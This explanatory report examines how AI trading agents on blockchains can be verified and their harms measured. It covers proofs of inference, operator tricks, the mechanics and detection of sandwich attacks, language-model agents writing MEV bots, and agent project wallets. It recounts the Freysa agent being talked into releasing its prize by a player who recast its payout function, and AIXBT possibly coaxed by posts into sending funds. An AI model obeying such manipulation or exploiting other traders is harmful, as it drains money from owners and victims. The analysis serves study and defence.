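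Proofs have quickly become faster and cheaper. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still called the costs prohibitive. By November, Sable could prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Qwen3-32B, the model in the example, took 121.8 seconds.

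FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industry partners, proves answers from a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and an overhead of 72 to 94 times ordinary inference. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

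According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only the model's top choice for the next token after a given text, not random sampling. One output token may be enough to prove "buy", but not which crypto token to buy or how much. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to cover random sampling and hidden prompts in commercial services, but a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

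These methods still require some trust. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. With a closed model, the commitment shows that the same weights produced every answer, but not that they are the weights the company advertised.

Proving all 7.5 million model calls in DX Terminal Pro at Sable's price would have cost about $480,000, assuming each call used 4,096 tokens and its model cost as much to prove as Qwen2.5-32B. Proving only the 300,000 or so calls that led to actions would have cost about $19,000, but decisions to stay out of the market would have gone unproved.

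Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) argues for such proofs from the customer's point of view. Someone who pays for a particular model can't tell from the text whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper one. A proof solves this problem well because the customer wrote the prompt and receives the answer directly. But a trading agent's operator usually controls both the prompt and what happens to the answer, so an outside evaluator needs more than this proof.

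### What an operator can still get away with

The table applies each method to the claim that Qwen decided on the 10 ETH purchase.

| Lie | Registry entry | Published hash | TEE | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model wrote the answer | Survives | Survives unless someone reruns Qwen | Ruled out if Qwen runs inside | Ruled out |
| The operator edited the log after the trade | Survives | Ruled out | Ruled out if the TEE signs the log | Ruled out for the proved prompt and answer |
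| The operator ignored Qwen and signed its own trade | Survives | Survives | Ruled out if the only key is inside | Survives unless the wallet's contract demands a proof |
| A person put the decision in the prompt | Survives | Visible once the prompt is disclosed | Visible if the code and prompt are public | Visible if the prompt is public |
| The operator chose the best of many runs | Survives | Harder if every run has a numbered hash | Ruled out within one wallet if the code allows one run per decision | Harder if the operator can't choose the random seed |
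| The prompt contained false data | Survives | Open to checking after disclosure | Ruled out for data the code fetches from a reliable source | Survives |

If a prompt reads "Buy 10 ETH of this token now", Qwen will probably answer "buy", and the proof that it did so will be valid. Disclosing the prompt exposes the trick, but harder cases require judgement, because users are supposed to give their agents instructions. No cryptographic test can determine how detailed an instruction must be before the decision is really the user's.

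Choosing among runs works because language models usually sample their answers at random. If Qwen recommended the purchase in only 5% of runs, an operator who tried forty times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one recommendation. Sable derives its random seed from a number that the client supplies, so the server can't choose it. But a trading operator is its own client, so the seed would have to come from somewhere else, such as a future block. The operator would also have to commit to the prompt before that block appeared, because otherwise it could get a new answer by changing as little as a comma.

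A proof also doesn't check whether the data in the prompt is true. If the operator enters half the true price of ETH, the proof will still correctly show what Qwen does with that price. A checker can compare on-chain prices in the prompt with the ledger. For news and other outside data, an oracle can certify the source but not the truth. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report, where the oracle can show which website the report came from but not whether it rained.

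An operator could combine these methods by running published code in a TEE in someone else's data centre, with a key created inside the TEE. The code could call Qwen on a fixed schedule, read prices from the chain and publish a hash of every prompt and answer. Ari Juels, a co-editor of the survey, said in the University of Bern's announcement that combining crypto and AI naively "can be like soldering Jell-O", but he expected careful combinations to produce reliable systems. This set-up would justify that confidence for a single wallet. However, the operator could still run forty such wallets with different strategies and show only the most profitable, and nothing on the ledger would identify the other thirty-nine as the operator's.

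## What trading bots show about measuring harm

A trader who loses money to a bot loses the same amount whether a person, a script or a language model chose the bot's trade. Researchers can therefore measure some kinds of harm without knowing who or what chose the trade. They have had years of practice, because bots on Ethereum have openly made money at other traders' expense since at least 2018.

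Anyone can use the ledger to calculate what the victim of a single attack lost, often to the cent. Counting attacks is harder, because many ordinary trades look like attacks and some attacks don't. Published totals depend heavily on how researchers distinguish attacks from ordinary trades.

### Making money from the order of trades

Bots earn maximal extractable value (MEV) by getting their trades into the right place in the queue, which they can do in several ways.

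Front-running means trading just before someone else's pending order. A bot that sees a large purchase of ETH in the public mempool can offer a higher fee to buy first, so the ETH it holds gains value when the large order raises the price. Back-running means trading just after an order. If a large purchase makes ETH more expensive in one pool than in another, the next trader can buy in the cheaper pool and sell in the more expensive one. This is arbitrage, and it brings the two prices back together. A sandwich attack combines a front-run and a back-run around the same victim's order. Bots also compete for liquidations. When the value of a borrower's collateral falls too far, a bot can repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount.

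Total MEV does not measure total harm, because it includes both back-runs and sandwiches. A back-run usually takes nothing from the trader it follows, whose order has already gone through, but a sandwich always makes the victim's price worse.

Some bots copy profitable transactions without needing information about the transactions' purpose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV's history, describes how Robinson and Konstantopoulos tried in 2020 to rescue money from a faulty contract. Bots detected the rescue transaction in the mempool and got their own transactions executed first. Robinson and Konstantopoulos called Ethereum a "dark forest", a name that others adopted.

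### A sandwich attack in numbers

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, charges no fee, and keeps the product of the two constant at 2 billion. A victim sends an order to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH. On its own, the order would bring the pool to 2,020,000 USDC and 2,000,000,000 / 2,020,000 = 990.10 ETH, so the victim would get 9.90 ETH. But an attacker sees the pending order and spends 50,000 USDC on ETH before it executes.

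| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker spends 50,000 USDC | 2,050,000 | 975.61 | 24.39 ETH |
| Victim spends 20,000 USDC | 2,070,000 | 966.18 | 9.43 ETH |
| Attacker sells 24.39 ETH | 2,019,032 | 990.57 | 50,968 USDC |

The victim gets 9.43 ETH instead of 9.90, and the attacker gains about 968 USDC. The pool ends up with 0.475 ETH more and 968 USDC less than on a day without the attack. At the closing price, these amounts differ in value by no more than about a dollar, so practically all of the victim's loss has gone to the attacker.

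If x is the pool's USDC at the start, f the attacker's payment and v the victim's, the attacker's gain is

v × (1 − x² / ((x + f)² + fv)).

As the attacker spends more, the gain approaches v, the full amount the victim paid. Something like this happened in March 2025, when a trader swapped 220,000 USDC for another dollar stablecoin and received only about 5,000. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use the case to introduce *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, their study of these attacks.

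A victim's main defence is a slippage tolerance, which cancels the trade if the price gets worse by more than a set percentage. In the example, a tolerance of 1% would limit the attacker to spending about 10,100 USDC and gaining about 202. Fees also reduce the attacker's gain. With a 0.3% pool fee and no tolerance set, it falls from 968 USDC to about 669, and the attacker still has to pay for gas and often for its place in the block.

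Anyone can repeat this calculation for a real attack. The exchange's contract logs what each trader paid in and took out, and the block fixes the order of the trades. A researcher looks up the pool's holdings just before the attacker's first trade, runs the victim's order against them, and compares the result with what the victim got. Because the contract's arithmetic always gives the same result for the same inputs, this calculation gives an unusually good estimate of what the victim would have received without the attack.

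It is still an estimate because it assumes that the victim would have sent the same order and that nobody else would have traded in the gap. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *No Place to Hide* that, without the front-run, an order that passes through several pools or asks for a fixed amount of the token might have put a different sum into the pool.

### The first counts

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV, which stood for "miner extractable value" because miners ordered Ethereum's transactions at the time. The researchers counted only the clearest cases, in which a single transaction made several trades and came out ahead in every token, and found at least $6 million of revenue. In one case from November 2018, someone had offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market price, probably because of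 a typing error. A bot bought the tokens from someone else and sold them to that buyer in the same transaction.

Arbitrage within a single transaction is easy to interpret because the transaction completes all its trades or none of them, and nobody would write one like it for any other purpose. A sandwich consists of two separate transactions with a stranger's in between, so researchers have to infer that the two belong together.

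Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, set out five rules for this:

1. The front-run, the victim's trade and the back-run are in the same block, in that order.
2. Each front-run pairs with exactly one back-run.
3. The first two trades go in the same direction and the third reverses them.
4. One address sends both of the attacker's trades, or both go to the same contract.
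5. The attacker sells between 90% and 110% of what it bought.

With these rules, they found 750,529 sandwich attacks on Ethereum in the 32 months to August 2021, which earned the attackers $174.34 million. Their better-known total of $540.54 million also includes arbitrage and liquidations. Both figures are traders' profits, so neither directly measures what victims lost.

Tightening any of these rules removes false positives but loses real attacks. In 17.57% of the sandwiches, the attacker used different accounts for the two trades, so a rule that required a single sender would have missed them. Linking trades through a shared contract catches those cases, but it can also link unrelated traders. Many people trade through a router, a public contract that finds a route through the pools and passes their orders on. If one router user happens to trade before a third person and another trades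 after, the two can look like one attacker.

### Attacks on private orders

Traders can avoid the public mempool by sending orders privately to block builders, the firms that assemble most of Ethereum's blocks. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) found in *Sandwiched and Silent* that 37.2% of victims began doing this within 60 days of their first recorded sandwich. Some would have switched anyway, because private orders were becoming more common, rising from about 32% of all Ethereum transactions in November 2024 to 50% the following February.

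Private orders were not safe either. Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 sandwich attacks on them in November and December 2024. Victims lost $409,237, with a median loss of $26.85, and attackers gained $293,786.

Both the count and the dollar amounts depend on other people's data. A service called ZeroMEV labelled and valued the front-runs, victims and back-runs. Mancino and Rezzoli treated an order as private if an archive of the public mempool had no record of it. But the archive sometimes stopped recording, so every public order it missed looked private. Heimbach and colleagues give this as part of the reason they found far fewer attacks.

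The largest profit from one attack was $37,965, but the largest loss was $2,745. An attack can have several victims, and some may have sent their orders publicly, but the gap is large enough to suggest valuation errors. The most profitable attack also accounts for 13% of all recorded profit, so the totals are best treated as rough estimates.

The study by Heimbach and colleagues is stronger. It covers six blockchains over three years, from July 2023 to June 2026. The researchers excluded hours in which the mempool archive held less than half the expected number of transactions. They also checked the remaining private orders against internal records at Flashbots, which runs private order services and employs one of the researchers.

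On Ethereum, researchers found that seven bots made 30,607 attacks on protected orders, which are sent by a route that is supposed to prevent front-running. The bots took $622,358 and kept $254,566 after spending 59% on fees. In the same period, 195 bots made 1.79 million attacks on public orders. On Solana, another blockchain, 8,631 bots kept about $345 million from 28 million attacks.

In public sandwich attacks, the bot's two trades usually sit right next to the victim's. In the attacks on protected orders, the median front-run was 58 transactions ahead of the victim's trade and the median back-run was 131 behind it. Almost half of these attacks spanned more than one block, so the rule that all three trades must share a block would have missed them.

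Heimbach and colleagues therefore looked for a sale up to five blocks after the purchase, as long as the amount sold was within 1% of the amount bought and someone else had also bought in between. A wider window lets in many more coincidences. To filter them out, the researchers kept only bots with at least 100 of these patterns. At least 60% of the patterns had to be profitable, and they had to make up at least 25% of the bot's trades. On Ethereum, at least two-thirds of a bot's attacks also had to target only private orders.

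This persistence rule is sensible. If a bot makes a million trades and a few thousand of them happen to form sandwiches, the pattern is probably an accident. But the thresholds matter a great deal for some of the results:

- Seven bots on Ethereum pass the test for private orders at any cut-off from 66% to 80%. At 50% there would be 15, and with no cut-off 31.
- If attacks had to make up 33% of a bot's trades instead of 25%, the count of public attacks would fall from 1.79 million to 0.76 million. One bot with 985,291 attacks has a share of 29.3%.
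- Lowering the same threshold to 10% would raise the count on Base from 1,889 attacks to 9,144.

The finding of seven specialist bots is therefore fairly reliable, but more than half of the public total depends on a difference of a few percentage points in one rule.

The thresholds also help explain the disagreement with Mancino and Rezzoli. A single bot made 65% of the private attacks in their data. If a bot like that mostly attacks public orders, the later count excludes it, even if some of its victims did send their orders privately. Only one of the seven specialist bots was active in November 2024, and none in December. So the two studies largely counted different bots, and fixing the gaps in the archive would not make their totals match.

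### Tracing bots to one owner

The seven bots on Ethereum appear to belong to one entity. The first clue was that six of them had worked in turn, each taking over from the last within a week.

Heimbach and colleagues then compared the bots' contracts. They reduced each contract's code to a list of instructions, removed the embedded data, and grouped contracts that shared at least 75% of their three-instruction sequences. This gave one group of three and one of four. The contracts' functions were similar enough to merge the two groups. The researchers also found that one account had deployed the contracts for six of the bots and had sent money to the account that deployed the seventh.

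The last piece of evidence is the most convincing. People copy each other's code, so similar contracts could have different owners, but a stranger is much less likely to pay for a rival's deployment.

On Tron, another blockchain, the researchers had little code to compare but still linked nine of twelve bots. All nine got their first money from the same wallet within 38 days. That wallet had paid only 15 addresses in total, so it wasn't an exchange with thousands of customers. No two of the nine bots attacked the same pool, as one would expect if somebody had divided the work between them.

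These methods can help find the operator with forty wallets who shows only the best one, if that operator has been careless or has seen no reason to hide. Someone who wrote a new contract for each bot and funded it separately from a large exchange would probably look like several unrelated people. Studies are therefore more likely to overcount owners than to undercount them.

### Patterns that only look like attacks

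Base and most other layer 2 networks have no public mempool, so a bot normally can't see a victim's order in time to attack it. Gogol and colleagues nevertheless found 54,527 sandwich-shaped patterns on five of these networks between January and September 2025, nearly all of them on Base. They concluded that about 95% were not real attacks.

They had already removed the most obvious false positives, such as arbitrage within a single transaction. To deal with routers, they identified a trader by its wallet if it used a well-known router and by its contract if it used its own. They then checked whether the remaining patterns made sense as attacks.

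In a real sandwich, the attacker normally sells what it has just bought, so the two trades are about the same size. On Base, the sizes were within 10% of each other in only 14.3% of the patterns. The bots also didn't specialize in sandwiches. The typical bot made more than 6,000 transactions a day but had only 14 of these patterns in nine months. With that much trading, a few trades will fall on either side of a stranger's purchase by chance.

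These two findings are good evidence that most of the patterns were accidental. The study's profit estimates, which show a median loss of $2.23 on Base, are much weaker evidence, because Gogol and colleagues calculated them from a formula instead of reading them from the bots' balances. Without fees, the formula gives the attacker's gain as about f(v − f)/x. In the worked example, the formula gives a loss of 750 USDC, but the attacker actually gains 968 USDC.

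The error matters because the formula gives a loss whenever the attacker spends more than the victim. On Base, the median first trade was $2,230 and the median victim's trade was $1,224, so the formula would have given losses for many of the patterns regardless of what the bots earned. The formula also implies that an attacker should spend half as much as the victim, and the researchers count departures from this ratio as evidence against an attack, but the exact arithmetic has no such optimum. The size check alone rejects about 85% of the patterns, which is a safer figure than 95%.

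The later study supports the main conclusion. Heimbach and colleagues found only 1,889 attacks on Base in three years, which took a total of $3,031, and none by persistent bots on Arbitrum. But 239 of the Base attacks happened in early 2025, while Gogol and colleagues were collecting data. All 239 spanned several blocks, so a search within single blocks could not have found them.

### What the ledger leaves out

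The ledger doesn't show how an order travelled before it reached a block. This gap is growing, because the public mempool carried 60% of Ethereum's swaps in mid-2023 but less than 20% by mid-2026. Researchers who want to know how a bot learned of a private order need records from the companies that handled it.

Heimbach and colleagues had some of these records, which point to order-flow auctions. These services show pending orders to traders, who bid for the right to back-run them, or trade immediately after them. Part of the winning bid goes to the user. At least 62.7% of the victims' orders had passed through one of these auctions. Some services showed approved traders the whole order and trusted them not to misuse it. Others hid part of it, but a bot could sometimes combine two partial views. For example, one service published a scrambled code for each real order, and another mixed real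 orders with decoys. A bot could scramble the second service's entries in the same way and check them against the first service's codes to find the real orders. The records show that this was possible, but not that the attackers did it.

The ledger does not record trades on conventional exchanges. Suppose a bot buys 10 ETH from a pool at 2,000 USDC each and sells them on an ordinary exchange at 2,010. It has made 100 USDC, but the ledger shows only the purchase. If the bot then sells 6 ETH to the same pool for an unrelated reason, and a stranger has bought ETH in between, the result looks like a badly executed sandwich. Gogol and colleagues suggest that such hidden trades explain why so many of their patterns had mismatched sizes. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the mismatch and had no exchange records to confirm it. Judging any trading agent by its wallet has the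 same problem, since a wallet that seems to lose money may belong to someone who is making a profit overall.

The ledger doesn't record intent either. The persistence rule stands in for it, on the assumption that nobody profitably sandwiches other traders hundreds of times by accident. This works for a bot's overall behaviour but not for individual trades. When several people's orders sit between a bot's two trades, as in about 12% of the attacks on protected Ethereum orders, the record doesn't show which of them the bot was targeting.

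Even a seemingly clear victim may not be an ordinary trader. The bot behind the 239 attacks on Base in early 2025 mostly targeted three wallets that spent similar amounts of ETH on a different new token about every two minutes, so it could predict their orders without seeing them. Heimbach and colleagues traced the wallets' money and found that the buyers and the creators of the tokens were part of the same operation, apparently set up to launch tokens and then buy them. Calculated sandwich losses include this operation's losses just as they would a saver's, and they would also include losses on bait that someone had set to trick the bot. Researchers have to judge for themselves whether such losses count as harm.

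### From bots to language-model agents

The bots in these studies mostly ran fixed code, and language models are usually too slow to replace them in live attacks. But a model can write the code in advance. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EVAGE*, built a team of language-model agents that wrote working bots for sandwich attacks and other kinds of MEV, adapted them to new exchanges and blockchains, and came up with five new variants of known strategies, all for less than $60 in model use.

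Most of the improvement came from choosing better trade sizes. In one example, a trader had just sold a large amount of ETH. The standard strategy spent 238,026 USDC buying some of it and made 9.80 ETH. The agents' version spent 1.9 million USDC and made 71.32 ETH. The researchers tested the bots on past blocks, which avoided the ethical problem of taking money from real people. But the results look better than they would be in practice, because the researchers assumed that the bots had unlimited money and because historical rivals can't respond to a new competitor.

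The bot studies apply almost unchanged to bots written by language models. Once the code is written, such a bot runs it like any other bot and leaves the same traces. The ledger doesn't show who wrote the code, so language models may have written some of the bots that researchers have already counted. In those cases, the decision to exploit other traders would have been made in a conversation before the first trade.

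When an agent chooses each trade as it goes, a victim's loss can still be calculated, because a pool's arithmetic is the same for every trader. But the detection rules may miss the harm, because they require a hundred or more repetitions of one pattern. A language-model agent could harm a hundred people in different ways without repeating any pattern often enough to be detected. Lowering the threshold would bring back the false positives it was meant to remove.

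Success rates don't carry over from bots to agents either. Bots that attacked public orders on Ethereum made a gain before fees in 98.9% of cases. A bot whose code stays the same will probably do about as well next week if the market stays similar. But an agent's behaviour can change whenever its user edits the instructions or its operator switches models, so a long history may cover several different decision-makers.

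Agents can also be victims. Alqithami warns that an agent which acts consistently and often can become a regular source of income for attackers. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, tried to measure this with a simulated agent that traded about every ten periods. A simulated attacker used the agent's last 20 trades to predict when and by which route it would trade next. The attacker was right every time when the agent was fully regular, 54% of the time when the agent's trading was moderately random, and 16% of the time when it was highly random. Randomness also reduced the agent's trading profit.

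The simulated agent followed simple rules and had no language model, so these percentages are weak evidence about real agents. The three wallets on Base show that scripts do face this danger, even on a network that hides pending orders. The danger to the agents in DX Terminal Pro is less clear. Their software called the model at regular intervals, but few of the calls led to a trade, so the timing of their trades would have been harder for an outsider to guess. Anyone could test this by trying the same kind of prediction on the public trades of real agents.

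## What the wallets of AI agent projects show

Some projects publish a wallet's address and announce that an AI agent manages the money in it. These announcements let researchers identify agent wallets without guessing from the wallets' behaviour, but researchers have to trust that the announcements are true. The most thorough study of such wallets could not confirm that an AI had made the trades.

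*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) found that the treasuries of 11 projects were $34.3 million in profit, while holders of the projects' own tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million. Most of the holders' loss comes from a single project, and neither figure measures how well an agent trades.

### Ten projects out of 1,900

The researchers began with about 1,900 AI-tagged projects listed by CoinGecko, which tracks token prices, and 182 venture-funded ones from Messari, a fundraising database. They kept those that met three conditions:

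1. The project runs on public blockchains and uses decentralised exchanges, lending markets or similar services.
2. Its main purpose is investment, which includes giving trading advice.
3. It presents itself as using AI.

The third condition tests only the marketing, because the researchers wanted to examine the claims afterwards. The conditions left 1,035 projects. The researchers then excluded software that people run for themselves and picked ten projects to study. They favoured the largest of each type and made sure the ten differed in how they raised money and how much of their trading was public.

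Three of the ten projects actively traded: Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models. Two put users' money into passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. These ten cases can't establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the vast majority of "agents" do not trade autonomously. The researchers chose the projects for variety, so the proportions mostly reflect that choice. The categories don't measure autonomy either, because a passive strategy can run for months without a person, while a person can be controlling an active trader. The paper also describes all three active traders as using pooled funds, although it lists Alpha Arena as using its own money.

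The interviews are better evidence on this point. Yu and colleagues spoke to core contributors at ElizaOS and Virtuals, the two main platforms for building such agents. ElizaOS is a free toolkit that puts wallet balances, prices and past conversation into a prompt, and a language model then picks an action from a list. Trading is an optional plugin, one of more than 90, so an ElizaOS agent may be unable to trade. Virtuals is a launchpad on Base. Developers had used it to launch more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, each with a token the public can buy.

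The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other services, with "not a ton" capable of advanced execution. Both teams had commercial reasons to claim the opposite, which makes their statements somewhat more credible. But these were two teams' impressions in 2025, and neither team gave a count.

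### Who signed the trades

Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses. Yu and colleagues could follow the transactions but couldn't verify, for any of the four, whether software had started them or a person had signed them by hand. Reading the source code doesn't help much. ElizaOS's code is public, but outsiders can't see which plugins a particular agent is running.

ai16z, the largest project in the study, shows how long this uncertainty can last. Later renamed Eliza, it launched on Solana in October 2024 as an investment fund to be managed by an AI version of the investor Marc Andreessen. The project's own notes describe autonomous trading as a plan. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), the agent should be able to trade for itself and "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". Two days later, the agents were on test servers, with paper trading still to come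 before live trading, according to ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024). At about the same time, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people were trading the money in funds advertised as AI-managed.

None of this rules out that the software took over later. In April 2026 an investor filed a proposed class action alleging that the project had falsely advertised its agent as autonomous, according to Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reported in August that the project had settled by handing over what remained of its treasury. The project's founder, Shaw Walters, called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on who had been trading, and almost two years of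 public transactions had not established it either.

### How the study calculated gains and losses

Each project in the performance study had its own publicly traded token. It also had a treasury, a wallet holding a mix of other tokens that the agent supposedly managed. Yu and colleagues calculated profits for 11 treasuries on Solana and for every wallet that had held one of the 11 projects' tokens. They left out Virtuals because its users must buy a shared currency before they can buy any agent's token, which makes it hard to link holdings to a particular agent.

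The researchers worked from each wallet's balance at the end of each day. They counted any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale. They matched each sale with the oldest tokens in the wallet and valued the remaining tokens at the latest price.

Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. If the oldest tokens count as sold first, the first 100 made $100 and the next 50 lost $50, so the realised profit is $50. If the price then falls to $0.50, the remaining 50 tokens, which cost $150, are worth $25, an unrealised loss of $125. The wallet has lost $75 overall. The order in which tokens count as sold affects only the split between realised and unrealised profit. The total is always the money from sales plus the value of the remaining tokens, minus what the wallet paid, which here is $300 + $25 − $400 = −$75.

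Daily balances miss traders who buy and sell a token within the same day. Yu and colleagues expect this to matter mainly for very active wallets, and they are probably right for most days. But a new token's price can multiply within hours of launch, so the missing traders may include some of the biggest winners.

Free tokens cause a more serious error, because the method counts them as purchases at the market price. Suppose a founder receives newly created tokens worth $1 million at that price. If the tokens become worthless, the method records a $1 million loss, although the founder paid nothing. If the founder sells them the next day at the same price, it records no profit. In both cases, the holders' combined result looks $1 million worse than it was.

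The same error affects the treasuries. ai16z's notes of 25 October mention a large transfer of DegenAI tokens to the fund, and DegenAI was later among the fund's biggest holdings. The method would have counted that transfer as an investment and any later price rise as the treasury's profit.

### Where the losses were

Each project's number of wallets and average result show how much it contributed to the total at the end of February 2026.

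| Project | Wallets | Holders' combined result | Median wallet | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | about −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | In profit |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | At a loss |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | In profit |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | about −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | In profit |
| Seven others | 81,642 | about −$53.9 million | $0.00 to −$21.05 | Several at a loss |

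Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets and 87% of the net loss. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. Yu and colleagues don't identify the owner, who may have bought the tokens and lost the money, or may have received free tokens that the method priced as a purchase. The $191.7 million figure, if quoted as the public's loss on AI trading agents, therefore depends heavily on this one project.

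The total also doesn't show how much money changed hands among holders. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 of 259,016) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. All profitable wallets together must therefore have gained about $2.2 billion, and the losing wallets must have lost about $2.4 billion. An error of under 10% in either figure could erase the net loss or double it. The finding that gains were highly concentrated is more reliable, although one person can own many wallets and an exchange can hold thousands of customers' tokens in a single wallet.

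The amounts were small for most wallets. About 62% lost money, but the median loss was under $30 on every project and zero on two of them. The 925,323 "token holders" are the sum of the 11 projects' wallet counts, so anyone who held three of the tokens was probably counted three times.

The treasury figure is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues say the treasuries "retain" over $30 million in paper gains, meaning profits on tokens they have not sold. But ai16z's treasury, worth $23.0 million at its peak, held only $138,957 at the end of November 2025. Unless it recovered sharply over the winter, nearly all of its recorded profit came from tokens that had already left the wallet. The method counts those tokens as sold, even if the treasury only moved them.

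### Why holders' losses don't measure trading skill

Suppose an agent doubles a treasury of $100,000 while the total value of its token falls from $10 million to $1 million. Someone who bought the token at its peak has lost 90%, even though the agent traded well. The buyer's money went to whoever sold the token, so the agent never had it to invest.

At their peaks, ai16z's tokens were worth $2.72 billion and its treasury $23.0 million, so buyers were paying about $118 for each dollar the agent could have managed. For Axelrod the ratio was about 10,100. The paper also puts Vader AI above 10,000, but its own figures give about 5,200. At ratios like these, even a very profitable trade could add little to the treasury backing each token, compared with the token's price. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its token holders gained overall, whereas Aiccelerate DAO's treasury made money while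 its token holders lost overall.

The study's market benchmark has the same problem. The agent tokens fell 93% on average from their highest prices, while SOL, Solana's own currency, fell 54% from peak to trough. This is good evidence that the tokens were bad investments at the top of the market. Measuring the agents' skill would require comparing the treasuries' trades with simply holding SOL, but the study compared only the tokens.

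The agents may not have caused the holders' losses. Yu and colleagues point out that the tokens rose and fell together, which suggests that general enthusiasm for AI tokens mattered more than anything a particular agent did. A lawsuit described in the ABA Journal alleges that Zerebro's founders secretly controlled the token's supply and ran an undisclosed market-making operation. If the allegation is true, the study's figures for Zerebro rest partly on prices that the founders influenced.

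Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies and tokens, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. These ties give little reason to doubt the losses, which reflect badly on the industry. They matter more when Yu and colleagues interpret the results as signs of an immature market rather than an inherently flawed model, because both firms would benefit if investors believed the market will mature. It may well do so, but one boom and bust isn't enough evidence that it will.

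### Three agents that lost money

Totals for thousands of wallets reveal little about why an agent did something, but individual incidents can be more informative, at least when somebody has published the agent's instructions or logs.

In Freysa, a game released in November 2024, players paid to send messages to a language-model agent that controlled a prize pool and had instructions never to pay it out. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, each message raised the price by 0.78%, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. After 195 players had made 482 attempts, one of them won $47,316.

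The players paid their fees on Base, so even failed attempts left a public trace, which is rare. The rule was also public, so the payout was clearly a failure, but learning how it happened requires the conversation. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison found the agent's prompt and code openly available and recovered what he believed was the winning exchange from the game's website. In that exchange, the player persuaded the model that its function for releasing money was for accepting it, then offered a donation. On the ledger alone, this would look the same as the developers deciding to end the game.

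Players also won the next two rounds, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. But in the third, the task was to get Freysa to say "I love you", so paying the winner was the correct result, and counting that payout as a failure would be a mistake.

AIXBT, an agent built on Virtuals, posts commentary on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025, about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, left one of its wallets. The ledger shows the amount and destination, but not why the transfer happened. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported two explanations. The maintainer said that an attacker had broken into the dashboard used to control the agent and that nobody had manipulated the agent itself. The article suggested that the attacker had used social media posts to coax the agent into paying, possibly while also controlling part of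 the system.

The two accounts differ on whether the model was at fault. If the attacker had access to the dashboard, the theft was an ordinary security failure that a better model might not have prevented. If posts alone were enough, the model failed, and so did whatever checks should have stopped the payment. The maintainer had a reason to prefer the first account, and no detailed technical report had appeared when the article came out. The case is therefore poor evidence about the model's reliability, though it is good evidence that money was lost. It also shows a weakness in the classification by Yu and colleagues, which lists AIXBT as an adviser even though the wallet its maintainers called a "simulation wallet" held real ETH.

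Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent **Lobstar Wilde** with OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, and gave it $50,000 in February 2026. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply. Two days after Pash funded the wallet, someone on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of the token instead.

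*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (pashpashpash), attributes the loss to the agent's missing memory. An overlong tool name had crashed the agent's session, and the new session had no record of the gift from the token's creators. The agent read its old messages and resumed its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to give away. This time it checked its balance after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, and mistook them all for the tokens it had just bought.

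The ledger can show whether the wallet made a small purchase just before the transfer, but it can't show the crash or the missing memory. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reported that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention brought in trading fees, and the wallet reportedly ended the weekend with more than $300,000. A small purchase followed by a huge transfer would fit either an accident or a publicity stunt, so confirming Pash's detailed and plausible account would require the agent's logs.

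Sources disagree on the size of the loss. Pash put it at $450,000 and SolanaFloor at about $441,000, while the agent itself, in a post quoted by ForkLog, put it at a quarter of a million. The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes and reportedly got only $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers at the listed price. Yu and colleagues also valued treasuries at listed prices, and those treasuries mostly held small, thinly traded tokens. If similar discounts applied, the treasuries' paper gains would have shrunk drastically once anyone tried to sell.

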